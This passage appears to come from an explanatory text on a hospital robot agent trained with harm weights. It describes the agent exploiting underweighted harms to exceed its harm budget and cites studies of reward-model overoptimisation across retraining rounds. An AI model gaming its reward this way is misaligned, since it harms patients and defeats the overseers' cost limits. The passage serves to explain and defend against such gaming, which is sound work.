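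When an audit finds an error, she can correct the weight and train again. Suppose three harms of severity 10 have weights of 5, 8 and 20. The agent first exploits the weight of 5 and does twice the permitted harm. After she corrects that weight to 10, the agent exploits the weight of 8 and does 1.25 times the permitted harm. A second correction brings the harm within the budget. Each round exposes the next-lowest weight, so she should do this in simulation, before the robot has contact with any patient. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found a similar pattern with repeated retraining of a reward model. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust approach, though it left less room to improve the policy.

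The search by He and colleagues applied the same principle to costs by scoring agents on their original violations, not on the cost it was adjusting. In Safety Gym, the simulator counts those violations automatically, but the hospital would need people to judge severity again after every round of training.
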